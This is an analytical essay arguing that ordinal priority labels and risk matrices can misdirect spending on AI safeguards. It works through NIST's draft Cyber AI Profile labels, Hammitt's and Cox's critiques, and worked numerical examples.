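# How ordinal priority labels for AI safety controls can misdirect mitigation effort

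## What a priority label says about a control

A priority label is a word or number from an ordered scale that a guide assigns to a safeguard to show how soon, or how strongly, it deserves attention. Security and risk managers have used such labels for decades, and AI guidance now uses them too. In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft cybersecurity profile for AI that sorts its recommended outcomes into High, Moderate and Foundational priorities. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), a background paper for a public working session on the draft, says prioritization can help organizations decide what to address first when resources are limited.

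Suppose a team has $1 million to spend this year on a list of AI safeguards, each with one of those three labels, and cannot afford them all. The obvious policy is to fund everything marked High, then everything marked Moderate, until the money runs out. Whether that policy achieves the greatest risk reduction for the money depends on what the labels measure, and mostly on what they leave out.

### Controls

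A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or size of a harm. (AI researchers also use "AI control" for a research programme on containing models that may work against their developers, which is not the sense used here.) In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) define a mitigation in almost the same way, as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Using that definition, they extracted 831 distinct mitigations from 13 guidance documents. No organization can start on all 831 at once, so it has to put them in some order, with or without labels.

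Four examples show the range of controls. Access limits on model weights restrict who can reach the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so these limits make theft less likely. Misuse filters screen users' requests and the system's answers, and block harmful material. Logging records what users and the system did. It stops nothing by itself, and its value depends on how people use the record. Incident response consists of plans and tools for containing harm after something has gone wrong, so it mainly reduces the size of a loss and does little to make one less likely.

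All of these controls require spending on salaries and software, and they have other drawbacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but add that filters need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. They also note that stronger safeguards can make a system less useful, and they found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. Any number a team assigns to an AI control is therefore likely to be a rough estimate, which is a large part of why teams like labels.

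### Order without distance

High, Moderate and Foundational form an ordinal scale, which gives order but not distance. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by which changes to their numbers leave them as good as before. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. His classic example is the hardness scale for minerals, which would order them equally well with any other set of increasing numbers.

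An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or money, also has equal steps but has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be twice another. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the rule using the example of length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so on Stevens's argument a statistic is acceptable only if it remains valid when we switch between them.

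The result of adding up priority labels depends on the numbers chosen to represent them, even when the controls and the order of the labels stay the same. If High counts as 3, Moderate as 2 and Foundational as 1, then one High control plus one Foundational control scores 4, the same as two Moderate controls. Values of 10, 2 and 1 preserve the same order, but the first pair then scores higher, 11 to 4. With 5, 4 and 1, which also preserve the order, the first pair scores lower, 6 to 8.

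The same problem affects the many scoring schemes that multiply a likelihood rating by a severity rating. On a scale of 1 to 3, a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 1 scores 3, below a risk that rates 2 on both and scores 4. If the top level is coded as 5 instead of 3, the first risk scores 5 and ranks higher. Dividing a control's label by its cost also gives a ranking that depends on the coding. A High control at $300,000 ranks below a Moderate one at $100,000 under the 3-2-1 coding (1 against 2 per $100,000), but above it under the 10-2-1 coding (about 3.3 against 2).

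To compare packages with different numbers of controls, a team needs a ratio scale, which has both equal steps and a true zero that means no benefit. Suppose one control scores 8 and two others score 3 each on a scale with equal steps but no true zero. The single control outscores the pair by 8 to 6. Adding 10 to every score, which an interval scale allows, puts the pair ahead by 26 to 18, only because it contains more controls.

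Stevens conceded that psychologists often averaged ordinal data with fruitful results, and he thought that outlawing the practice would serve no good purpose, although the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, went further and objected to using his categories to guide the design of statistical software, arguing that this ignored both old criticisms and newer developments in data analysis. Their objection is a good argument against a blanket ban on calculation, but it is less useful to someone allocating a budget, because it does not supply the missing distances between labels. If a team has good reason to think that a High control does about three times as much as a Moderate one, it can use that ratio, but the reason has to come from something other than the labels.

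### Risk, worth and urgency

Besides not showing how far apart controls are, a priority label can leave unclear what is being ranked. It could reflect the size of the risk that the control addresses, the control's value against that risk, or the urgency of acting. The same controls can rank differently on each of these.

Environmental policy has long dealt with the difference between how large a risk is and how much good it does to act on it. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that its spending followed public fears more closely than its own staff's view of the largest risks, and it took up comparative risk analysis, a method of ranking environmental problems to guide budgets. The early studies ranked the risks that remained under existing controls. In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt argued that such a ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing risk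 as much as a budget allows. He drew three hypothetical risks, each with a curve showing how far it falls as spending rises. Risk A is the largest, followed by B and then C. But C, the smallest risk, has the steepest curve at the current level of spending, so the next dollar reduces risk most there, and the right order for new spending is C, A, B.

Theft of a model's weights may be the largest risk that an AI company faces, but the company may already have bought every cheap protection against it, so the next improvement would cost millions. Spending on a smaller risk that nobody has addressed could reduce risk much more per dollar.

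Hammitt also objected that a risk's rank depends on how analysts define the categories. Air pollution ranks high as a single item, but if an analyst splits it into ozone, particulates and carbon monoxide, some of the parts rank high and others low, and no principle determines how finely to split it. "Misuse of AI" could likewise be one very large risk or thirty smaller ones. Ranking actions by what they achieve per dollar avoids this problem, at least in principle, because an analyst can group actions that are about equally cost-effective.

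Ranking actions takes far more information than ranking risks, because it requires knowing how well each measure works, what it costs, and what new risks it creates. Ranking risks can be a reasonable shortcut when the largest risks are also the ones that fall fastest with spending, which tends to happen when exposure to different risks costs about the same to reduce. Whether AI risks meet that condition is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because there is little evidence on safeguards.

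A control's urgency differs from its value because it depends on how much would be lost by delay. Suppose that logging would cut a company's average losses by $1 million a year from the day it starts. Waiting six months would then cost $500,000. A safeguard against biological misuse might be worth $3 million a year, but only once the company's models can give dangerous help, which it expects in a year's time. Waiting six months to start on that safeguard would cost nothing, provided that it was still ready in time. The safeguard is worth three times as much per year as logging but is less urgent, and a single priority label cannot show both facts. Some AI developers already plan safeguards around when they will be needed. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", under which a developer adds specified safeguards when a model crosses a specified capability threshold.

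Most published criticism of ratings concerns ratings of risks, especially risk matrices, the tables that combine a likelihood category and a severity category into a risk rating. Priority labels rate controls instead, so how far this criticism applies to them depends on how they were assigned. If the writers of a guide mark a control High because it addresses a risk they rated high, any error in the risk rating carries over to the label, in addition to Hammitt's problem. If they judged the control directly, the labels are still coarse, since three categories cannot distinguish among hundreds of controls, but experiments on how people misjudge likelihood or severity apply only by analogy.

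### A test for wasted effort

Judging whether labels misdirect effort requires a standard for well-directed effort. The usual starting point is expected loss, which is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of losing $20 million and a 90% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of $2 million.

The marginal risk reduction of a control is the fall in expected loss from adding it to the controls already in place. If L(S) is the expected loss with a set of controls S in place, the marginal risk reduction of a further control c is L(S) − L(S + c). This value depends on which controls are in S. For example, an incident response team may achieve much more with good logs to read than with none.

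Dividing that reduction by the cost of the control gives the marginal risk reduction per dollar. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013), a blog post on conservation spending, gives benefit divided by cost as the first principle for ranking projects under a limited budget. Misallocation is spending that reduces risk less than another use of the same budget would. Its size is the difference in risk reduction between a plan and the best plan for the same budget.

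This example uses invented numbers. For simplicity, it assumes that the four controls do not affect one another and that the team must fund each in full or not at all.

| Control | Label | Cost | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits on weights | High | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Logging | Moderate | $0.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Misuse filter | Moderate | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
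| Incident response | Foundational | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |

A team with $1 million that follows the labels buys the access limits and cuts its expected loss by $3.0 million. Logging and incident response together would have cost $0.9 million and cut it by $3.6 million, so the team gives up $0.6 million of loss reduction, a sixth of what was achievable. The labels in the table are still correct, because a higher label always goes with a larger reduction. If the access limits cut expected loss by $4.0 million instead of $3.0 million, following the labels would be the best plan. The labels would be the same in both cases, so a team that sees only the labels cannot tell whether following them is the best plan.

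*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) measured this kind of gap in simulations, comparing budgets based on simple risk scores, such as probability times impact, with the best possible budgets. For the same cost, the scores could achieve as little as 60% of the possible risk reduction. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. The problems were artificial and the scores rated risks rather than controls, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how much effort priority labels for AI controls waste. But it shows that the gap can be large even under simplifying conditions that Cox chose to favour the scores.

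Few trustworthy figures exist for the last column of such a table when the controls are AI controls, which is an argument for using labels. It also makes misallocation in AI easier to define than to measure. But a team that works from labels still makes numerical judgements, without writing them down. Hammitt points out that a ranking implies trade-offs: someone who ranks the loss of 100 million acres of wetland as worse than the extinction of one songbird species, and the extinction as worse than the loss of 1 million acres, has valued the species somewhere between those two areas. Similarly, a team that buys one High control instead of two lesser ones at the same total price, to cut expected loss, has in effect judged that the one cuts it more than the two together.

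Not everyone judges controls by expected loss. A control that removes a 10% yearly chance of losing $1 million and a control that removes a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 billion both cut expected loss by $100,000 a year. Many people would pay more for the second, because a company or a society may not recover from the larger loss. Decision theorists account for this with expected utility, which weighs each loss by how bad it would be for the person deciding, so a loss of $1 billion can count for more than a thousand losses of $1 million. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) gives the greatest expected utility as one example of what a well-chosen set of risk-reducing activities should achieve. The test for misallocation works the same way with either measure, although the best plan may change. A team that gives catastrophe extra weight has to say how much.

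## The High, Moderate and Foundational labels in NIST's draft AI profile

NIST may drop these labels. It issued them in December 2025 in an "initial preliminary draft", the first of several planned versions, and took public comments until 30 January 2026. At a public working session on 28 April 2026, it said it would prefer to remove them. The slides from that session, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), list an Initial Public Draft as the next step but give no date. (COI stands for "community of interest", the outside participants who give feedback on the project.) NIST does not appear to have published that version by early December 2026, so this section examines the first draft.

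### Outcomes and Focus Areas

The draft applies an older NIST guide, the Cybersecurity Framework, to AI. The framework lists 106 outcomes of good security, called Subcategories, under six headings: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. For example, Subcategory PR.AA-01 is that an organization manages the identities and credentials of its authorized users, services and hardware. PR stands for Protect, and AA for the group of outcomes on identity, authentication and access.

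*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) gives every Subcategory three priority labels, one for each Focus Area, for a total of 318. The Secure Focus Area covers protecting the AI systems an organization uses, along with the data and suppliers behind them. Defend covers using AI to improve the organization's own cyber defences, and Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI.

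A Subcategory is broader than a control. Megas and colleagues link PR.AA-01, for example, to 14 entries in NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A High label for PR.AA-01 doesn't help a team decide which of those entries to fund first.

The framework is also voluntary, and according to the draft, a priority may be higher or lower for an organization depending on its environment, needs and tolerance for risk. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so a filter that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon gets no label of its own. Any fault in the labels is therefore limited to advice about one part of AI safety, in a draft that NIST published for comment.

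### The three definitions

Megas and colleagues assign High priority (1 in the tables) to the Subcategories they consider "the most critical to address the challenges for a Focus Area". An organization should typically address these "most immediately given available resources". Moderate (2) Subcategories "should be the next priority after implementing High Priority Subcategories". Foundational (3) covers outcomes that are generally important but "may not require the same level of urgency as higher priorities". According to a note, Foundational "does not equate to low priority", and all Subcategories should receive consideration.

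These definitions use three different criteria. High means both important and urgent. Moderate is defined only by its place in a queue, with no reason given for that place. Foundational means important but less urgent. An outcome that matters a great deal but can safely wait a year is therefore High if "most critical" decides the matter and Foundational if urgency does, and the definitions don't settle which. A few lines later, the draft describes its priorities as pointing to the capabilities with the greatest impact on AI-related challenges. That is the closest it comes to marginal risk reduction, but it is not part of any of the three definitions.

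The sequence is hard to follow literally because many High outcomes are never finished. For example, general staff training (PR.AT-01) is High in all three Focus Areas, and the draft says that organizations will need to update and repeat it often to keep pace with AI. An organization that waited to complete its High outcomes would never start on the Moderate ones. Most readers will presumably take the instruction loosely, but following it strictly means funding controls in label order, which can be wasteful.

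The draft says that its labels do not reflect how hard a Subcategory is to achieve. For example, carrying out a recovery plan after an incident (RC.RP-01) is Moderate in all three Focus Areas. According to the draft, recovery may require only restoring data from a backup, or it may require completely retraining a model. Those two jobs could differ greatly in cost. The only reference to cost in the label definitions is the phrase "given available resources".

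### How NIST set the priorities

Megas and colleagues describe choosing each Subcategory's priority as "a subjective exercise", based on observations in the field, expert judgement, or both. The draft as a whole also used a literature review and three public working sessions in August and September 2025, one for each Focus Area. The section that explains the priorities gives no scoring rule, so other experts could not repeat the exercise to check whether they reach the same labels.

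Expert judgement may well be the best method available, given how little evidence there is on AI safeguards. But it makes the written reasons important, because readers have nothing else to judge the labels by. The draft says that the notes beside each label include the rationale for every High or Moderate priority. They usually do, but at least three High priorities have no rationale. Under Thwart, network monitoring (DE.CM-01), the use of threat intelligence (DE.AE-07) and the sorting of incidents by priority (RS.MA-03) are all High, and their notes contain only the stock phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" and a pointer to the Defend column.

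It is also unclear what the experts were judging in Defend, because that column lists both opportunities to use AI and points to watch when doing so. For example, choosing and prioritizing recovery actions (RC.RP-02) is High in Defend and Foundational in the other two Focus Areas. The only AI-specific content beside the High label is an opportunity to use AI to work out which systems to restore first and to draft updates for stakeholders. So the label seems to mean that AI could be especially useful here, rather than that an organization faces a serious risk if it does nothing. A team looking for the largest risk reduction would want to know which of the two a label means.

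### What the labels look like in bulk

A count of the draft's six tables gives these totals.

| Focus Area | High | Moderate | Foundational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Defend | 28 | 43 | 35 |
| Thwart | 24 | 44 | 38 |
| Total | 75 | 120 | 123 |

Fewer than a quarter of the labels are High, so NIST avoided marking everything urgent. An organization that wants only to secure its own AI systems can start with 23 of the 106 outcomes.

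Much of that narrowing disappears for an organization that cares about all three Focus Areas. Only 30 Subcategories have the same label in each, and 24 are High in one Focus Area and Foundational in another. The draft's guide to reading the tables gives no rule for combining the three labels. If a team uses the highest label each Subcategory receives, 48 are High, 44 Moderate and 14 Foundational, which leaves nearly half the list High. Averaging the labels as numbers would spread the Subcategories out more, but the labels are ordinal, so the gaps between them may not be equal.

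The same outcome can reasonably have different labels. A process for handling reports of software vulnerabilities (ID.RA-08) is Foundational in Secure and Defend but High in Thwart, because AI lets attackers exploit vulnerabilities faster and at greater scale. The difficulty comes when a department has a single budget for the process and must reconcile the three labels to decide how soon to spend it.

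Six outcomes are labelled High everywhere: finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats, estimating their likelihood and impact, training staff, keeping logs, and analysing the causes of incidents. All except training produce information, which is useful only in combination with other controls.

Megas and colleagues use "standard cybersecurity practices apply" to mean that they found no considerations unique to AI and that an organization's existing security work is sufficient. The phrase appears beside 47 of the 50 Foundational labels in the Secure column, so the lowest label there nearly always goes to outcomes where AI changes little about the work. Incident response planning (ID.IM-04), one of the three exceptions, is Foundational even though its notes describe steps that ordinary plans would lack, such as cutting a model's access to tools and data or restoring an earlier version of the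 model.

The labels also don't consistently measure how much AI changes each outcome. Eight of the 24 High labels in Thwart come with the same stock phrase, and most of those eight are High because AI makes a familiar practice more pressing without changing how to do it.

The labels for a few outcomes show how these patterns play out.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) | High | Moderate | High |
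| Authenticating users, services and hardware (PR.AA-03) | Foundational | Moderate | Moderate |
| Protecting stored data (PR.DS-01) | High | High | Moderate |
| Protecting data in transit (PR.DS-02) | Foundational | Foundational | Foundational |
| Keeping log records (PR.PS-04) | High | High | High |
| Planning for incidents (ID.IM-04) | Foundational | Foundational | Moderate |

The draft doesn't explain why it ranks data in transit two levels below stored data in Secure. It gives the same examples of AI-specific concerns for both, that attackers can poison data and that data can leak. For stored data, it adds that a model will train badly if someone has tampered with its training data, and that the protections are the same as for other software.

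One possible explanation is that most organizations already encrypt data in transit. The draft assumes that its readers have a cybersecurity programme, so many Foundational labels make sense as "you should have this already", and new money can reasonably go elsewhere. The same label would be bad advice for an organization that had skipped the basics, because the missing control might reduce its risk more than any other on the list, despite being marked 3.

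### Working through PR.AA-01

Suppose a company lets an AI agent process its invoices, and the agent logs in with an employee's password. If a payment goes to the wrong recipient, the records will show that the employee made it. Megas and colleagues have this sort of problem in mind when they give PR.AA-01 a High label in Secure. They write that AI systems may need their own accounts and credentials, and that organizations need to be able to trace actions back to the AI system that took them.

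In Defend, the same outcome is Moderate. AI can flag unusual login activity that older rules would miss, and the profile recommends giving defensive AI agents their own traceable identities too. In Thwart, the label is High again, this time because AI will make it easier for attackers to get credentials. Ordinary credential management therefore matters more, although the practice itself stays the same.

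The three labels cover at least three jobs: creating accounts for AI systems, buying or building a tool that spots misuse of logins, and protecting the credentials that people and machines already have. A company might have spent years protecting existing credentials and done nothing about accounts for AI systems, though both jobs are labelled High under PR.AA-01. A progress report could then accurately mark the outcome as "mostly done" without showing the one gap that AI had opened. The notes beside the labels do make the difference between the jobs clear.

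Authentication, in which a system checks that a user or service is who it claims to be, appears two rows further down in the draft and is labeled Foundational under Secure. Giving an AI agent its own credentials achieves little if nothing checks them, but the labels do not record prerequisites of this kind. An organization with weak authentication that followed the labels would therefore issue the credentials before fixing the checks they depend on. An organization with good authentication would lose nothing by following the labels.

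### The comments and the four options

When NIST published the draft, it asked reviewers how AI-specific considerations should inform the priority of each Subcategory. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft as a whole, but has not said how many were about priorities. Its paper for the April working session reports that commenters thought the scheme needed clarification before anyone could use it in practice. Some wanted different terms, sharper definitions or an extra level. Others asked what it means for one Subcategory to have different priorities in different Focus Areas, and how NIST had arrived at the priorities.

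NIST put four options to the session:

1. Keep three levels, refine their definitions, and apply them consistently across all Focus Areas and Subcategories.
2. Move to four levels, with a new one for activities that should come first, similar to prerequisites.
3. Replace priority with a scale (minimal, significant, substantial) that shows roughly how far AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones.
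4. Drop priorities, and keep the rationales, considerations, opportunities and references.

In ordinary English, a foundation is what comes first, but NIST's scheme uses "Foundational" for the least urgent outcomes. The second option, the proposed fourth level, would have added the missing category for outcomes that should come first.

To illustrate the options, NIST filled in the entry for PR.AA-01 under each one. With four levels, its Secure label changes from 1 to 4, while Defend stays at 2 and Thwart at 1. Either 4 is a new level for things to do first, in which case the numbers no longer run in order of priority, or it is the lowest level, in which case the outcome has fallen from first to last. Under the third option, Secure becomes "Minimal" and Thwart "Substantial". But the notes for Secure describe new accounts for AI systems, while the notes for Thwart say that standard practices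 apply, which suggests the labels should be closer to the reverse. These entries were probably mock-ups to show the layout rather than considered judgements, but they show how easily a label can conflict with the text next to it.

NIST also offered new definitions in case the participants wanted to keep three levels. The highest level would be nearly unchanged. The middle level would cover outcomes that a Focus Area depends on but that are less critical than those at the highest level, though they might become a higher priority in some settings. In the note on the lowest level, NIST would no longer deny that the level means low priority, only that it means no priority. This is more candid, since the lowest of three priorities is a low priority in any ordinary sense. The new definitions would still mix importance with urgency and sequence, and they would add dependency.

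How participants voted is not clear from the slides that NIST posted.

### Why NIST preferred to drop them

Most of NIST's reasons concern the breadth of the audience. The draft is for any organization that uses AI, and its examples include restaurants forecasting demand, insurers setting premiums and power grids balancing loads. These organizations use AI differently, answer to different regulators and have security programmes that vary widely in maturity. NIST thinks priorities can work well in a profile for a single sector, where readers have more in common. It also pointed out that priorities are optional in profiles of this type, and that its existing profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing technology don't include them.

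NIST was also concerned that an organization might use the AI profile alongside another profile that ranks the same 106 outcomes differently. The organization would then have to reconcile the two, and others in its sector might reconcile them differently and lose the common language that profiles are supposed to provide. NIST also expected the priorities to become outdated quickly, because what is urgent for AI today may soon be normal business practice. It wanted to remove the ambiguity in Defend about whether a label reflects an opportunity, a consideration or both.

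The reason most directly relevant to wasted effort concerns budgets. Organizations may use the profile to justify requests for resources. NIST warned that if an outcome has the lowest priority in the profile but is critical to a particular organization, the profile may make the spending harder to justify. In this case, the security team knows what it needs, but the people who approve its budget rely on the label. The draft allows organizations to adjust the priorities, but this is a weak protection because a finance director who sees a 3 in a spreadsheet may never have read the page that allows the adjustment.

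NIST gave no example of an organization to which this has happened, and a preliminary draft is unlikely to have decided many budgets already. The mechanism is plausible, but a High label can also help a security team win money for a control that a sceptical board would otherwise refuse. The team would lose that argument if the labels were removed. NIST's paper contains no data on whether the labels block more good requests than they support. Its other reasons are also predictions about how people would read and use the scheme, and they don't include any measurement of how much risk reduction an organization would gain or lose by following the labels.

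Without the labels, organizations would set their own priorities with the help of the notes. NIST is also working on a separate series of documents on individual controls. NIST said in April that its staff start with a particular use of AI, assess its cybersecurity risks, and then select and adapt controls to manage them. The planned volumes cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and the secure development of AI systems, with publication continuing into early 2027. Priorities would be easier to defend in these volumes because NIST would know what kind of system it was protecting.

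## How coarse risk ratings merge and reverse unequal risks

NIST's experts set their labels by judgement, without a formula that critics could check. Risk matrices use an explicit rule to combine likelihood and severity categories into a rating, which organizations use to decide which risks to deal with first. Analysts can therefore work out when the rule gives the same rating to risks of very different size and when it ranks them in the wrong order.

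### How a risk matrix works

RDaSH's *APPENDIX 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from a National Health Service trust in England, is a typical example. Staff score a risk's consequence from 1 to 5 and its likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), then multiply the two. Scores of 1–3 count as Low, 4–6 as Moderate, 8–12 as High and 15–25 as Extreme, which gives this grid:

| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | Consequence 2 | Consequence 3 | Consequence 4 | Consequence 5 |
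|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (almost certain) | 5 Moderate | 10 High | 15 Extreme | 20 Extreme | 25 Extreme |
| 4 (likely) | 4 Moderate | 8 High | 12 High | 16 Extreme | 20 Extreme |
| 3 (possible) | 3 Low | 6 Moderate | 9 High | 12 High | 15 Extreme |
| 2 (unlikely) | 2 Low | 4 Moderate | 6 Moderate | 8 High | 10 High |
| 1 (rare) | 1 Low | 2 Low | 3 Low | 4 Moderate | 5 Moderate |

An AI company using this grid might score the theft of its model weights 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, and small formatting errors in a chatbot's answers 5 for likelihood and 1 for consequence. It would then rate both risks Moderate.

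According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, organizations may define the categories with words alone ("Remote", "Severe") or with numerical ranges, such as a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year at one site. Each cell can then hold a description of the risk, a score, or a priority category of High, Medium or Low, so a priority label is sometimes the output of a matrix.

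Some risk matrices add weighted scores instead of multiplying them. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army example that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6. An "almost never" catastrophe scores 2.8, just above an "almost certain" but negligible event at 2.6. Multiplying the same category scores would give 4 and 5, which reverses the order. Wall points out that the Army's matrix comes with no reason for the weights or for the numbers behind the categories.

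Risk matrices remain popular despite years of criticism. Taggart and Wilke (2025) report in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that forecasters and other warning services around the world increasingly use them to decide on hazard warnings, sometimes with perverse results.

### Very different risks under one rating

Suppose one cell of a matrix covers probabilities from 1% to 5% and losses from $1 million to $5 million. A risk at the bottom of both ranges has an expected loss of $10,000, and one at the top of both has an expected loss of $250,000. They get the same rating, although the second is 25 times as large as the first. This is called range compression, and it gets worse when many cells share a few grades, as in the NHS grid, which has 25 cells but only four grades.

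When one scale puts unequal risks in the same category, the overall ratings can also rank them in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies a US military standard to two example fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably happen often enough for the highest frequency category, even though the first happens 840 times a week, so only the size of a single spill separates their ratings. The 10-pound leak therefore rates High and the one-ounce leak Medium. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the other.

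Narrower categories reduce range compression, but they require better estimates. If a team thinks the yearly chance of a serious misuse incident is somewhere between 1% and 20%, a matrix with ten likelihood bands gives the team more bands to guess between without making its estimate more precise.

### Cox's three rules

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox sets out three rules a matrix must satisfy for its ratings to agree, even roughly, with risk measured as probability times consequence, and shows what follows from them. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the proofs clearly. The probability and consequence scales both run from 0 to 1, and red, yellow and green stand for the top, middle and bottom ratings.

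The most basic rule, which Cox called weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It places no requirement on yellow cells. Under this rule, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose that both scales are divided into fifths, and that a green cell covers probabilities and consequences from 0.4 to 0.6. The red cell to its right covers the same probabilities but consequences from 0.6 to 0.8. Multiplying probability by consequence, a risk in the green cell with 0.59 for both comes to 0.35, while a risk in the red cell with a probability of 0.41 and a consequence of 0.61 comes to only 0.25. The same reversal occurs wherever red and green cells share an edge, because lines of equal risk slope downwards and cut across both cells.

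Weak consistency also means that no cell in the left column or bottom row can be red. Every cell in the left column includes consequences close to zero, so it includes risks smaller than some in the green corner cell. The same holds for cells in the bottom row, which include probabilities close to zero. Weak consistency alone therefore requires a matrix to have at least three colours.

Betweenness requires that a small rise in probability and consequence not take a risk straight from green to red. This means any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red cell must pass through a cell of another colour. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy this, because a line through the centre goes directly from the bottom-left cell to the top-right one.

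Equal risks should ideally get equal ratings, but a grid cannot achieve this because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight. Cox's third rule, consistent colouring, applies this ideal only to the extreme ratings, red and green. A cell must be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in green cells. It must be green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in red cells. The cells in between are yellow.

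Together, the three rules force the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and they keep red out of the second column and the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three matrix with three colours then has only one possible pattern:

| Likelihood | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
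| Low | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

When consequences are capped at 1, consistent colouring makes the bottom-right cell green, because the largest risk in that cell is one third and the smallest in the red cell is four ninths. Many people would want the bottom-right cell to be yellow, since a rare disaster seems worth watching, and the NHS trust's grid rates the equivalent cell Moderate. The green rating depends on the cap. If the worst consequences have no realistic upper limit, as some people fear with AI, a rule that gives every unlikely disaster the lowest rating is hard to accept.

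Even a matrix that follows all three rules can rank only some pairs of risks with certainty. Suppose that probability and consequence are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then two risks can be ranked with certainty from their colours only if one is red and the other green. In the three-by-three matrix above, the chance of drawing such a pair at random is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. In the four-by-four version, it is about 22%. Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, and gave "less than 10%" as an example.

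In some of the other 90% of pairs, both risks have the same rating, so the matrix leaves them tied. In others, the ratings differ and are probably in the right order but might not be. The figure therefore does not mean that matrices get 90% of pairs wrong. How often differing ratings are in the right order depends heavily on which risks a team has to rank.

### A matrix that ranks risks backwards

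A simple two-by-two matrix splits probability P and consequence C at 0.5. A risk is Low if both are below 0.5, High if both are above, and Medium otherwise. If P and C are independent and evenly spread, a random Medium risk is larger than a random Low one about 83% of the time, so even this crude matrix ranks such pairs much better than a coin toss would.

Now suppose that all the risks lie on the line P = 0.75 − C, so that the more serious ones are less likely. Here are six of them:

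| Consequence C | Probability P | Rating | P × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every Low risk in the table, and along the whole line, is larger than every Medium one. A risk on the line is Low when C is between 0.25 and 0.5, and Medium when C is outside that range. None is High, because P and C add up to 0.75 and a High risk needs a sum above 1. The product C × (0.75 − C) is 0.125 at both boundaries, larger between them, with a peak of about 0.141 at C = 0.375, and smaller outside them. A team that dealt with Medium risks before Low ones would therefore get every comparison between the two wrong, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right, which is what Cox meant by calling matrices "worse than useless"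 for some sets of risks.

The reversal happens because a product is small if either factor is small. On this line, a risk can have one factor above 0.5 only if the other is below 0.25. The matrix rates such a risk Medium because of its one high factor, regardless of how far the other falls below 0.5. The Low risks have two middling factors, whose product is larger.

Negative correlation alone does not make the ratings misleading. On the line P = 1.25 − C, which has the same slope but lies farther from the origin, risks with middling values of both factors exceed 0.5 on both. They rate High, the rest rate Medium, and the matrix gets every High–Medium comparison right. Whether the ratings mislead therefore depends on both the correlation and where the risks fall relative to the cut-offs.

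The likelihood and severity of real hazards are often negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, suggest that risk management is one reason, since people work hardest to make the most serious events rare. AI risks may well follow the same pattern. Wrong answers are common and mostly do little harm, while developers put a lot of effort into preventing weight theft and stopping models from helping with biological weapons.

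Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for how common each one was. They assigned severities by judgement, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which met the condition Cox had warned about. Range compression was severe, with risks that differed a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3, all rated Low. But the matrix did not reverse any of the real infections, since those it rated Medium, such as Epstein-Barr virus at 90, were larger risks than those it rated Low.

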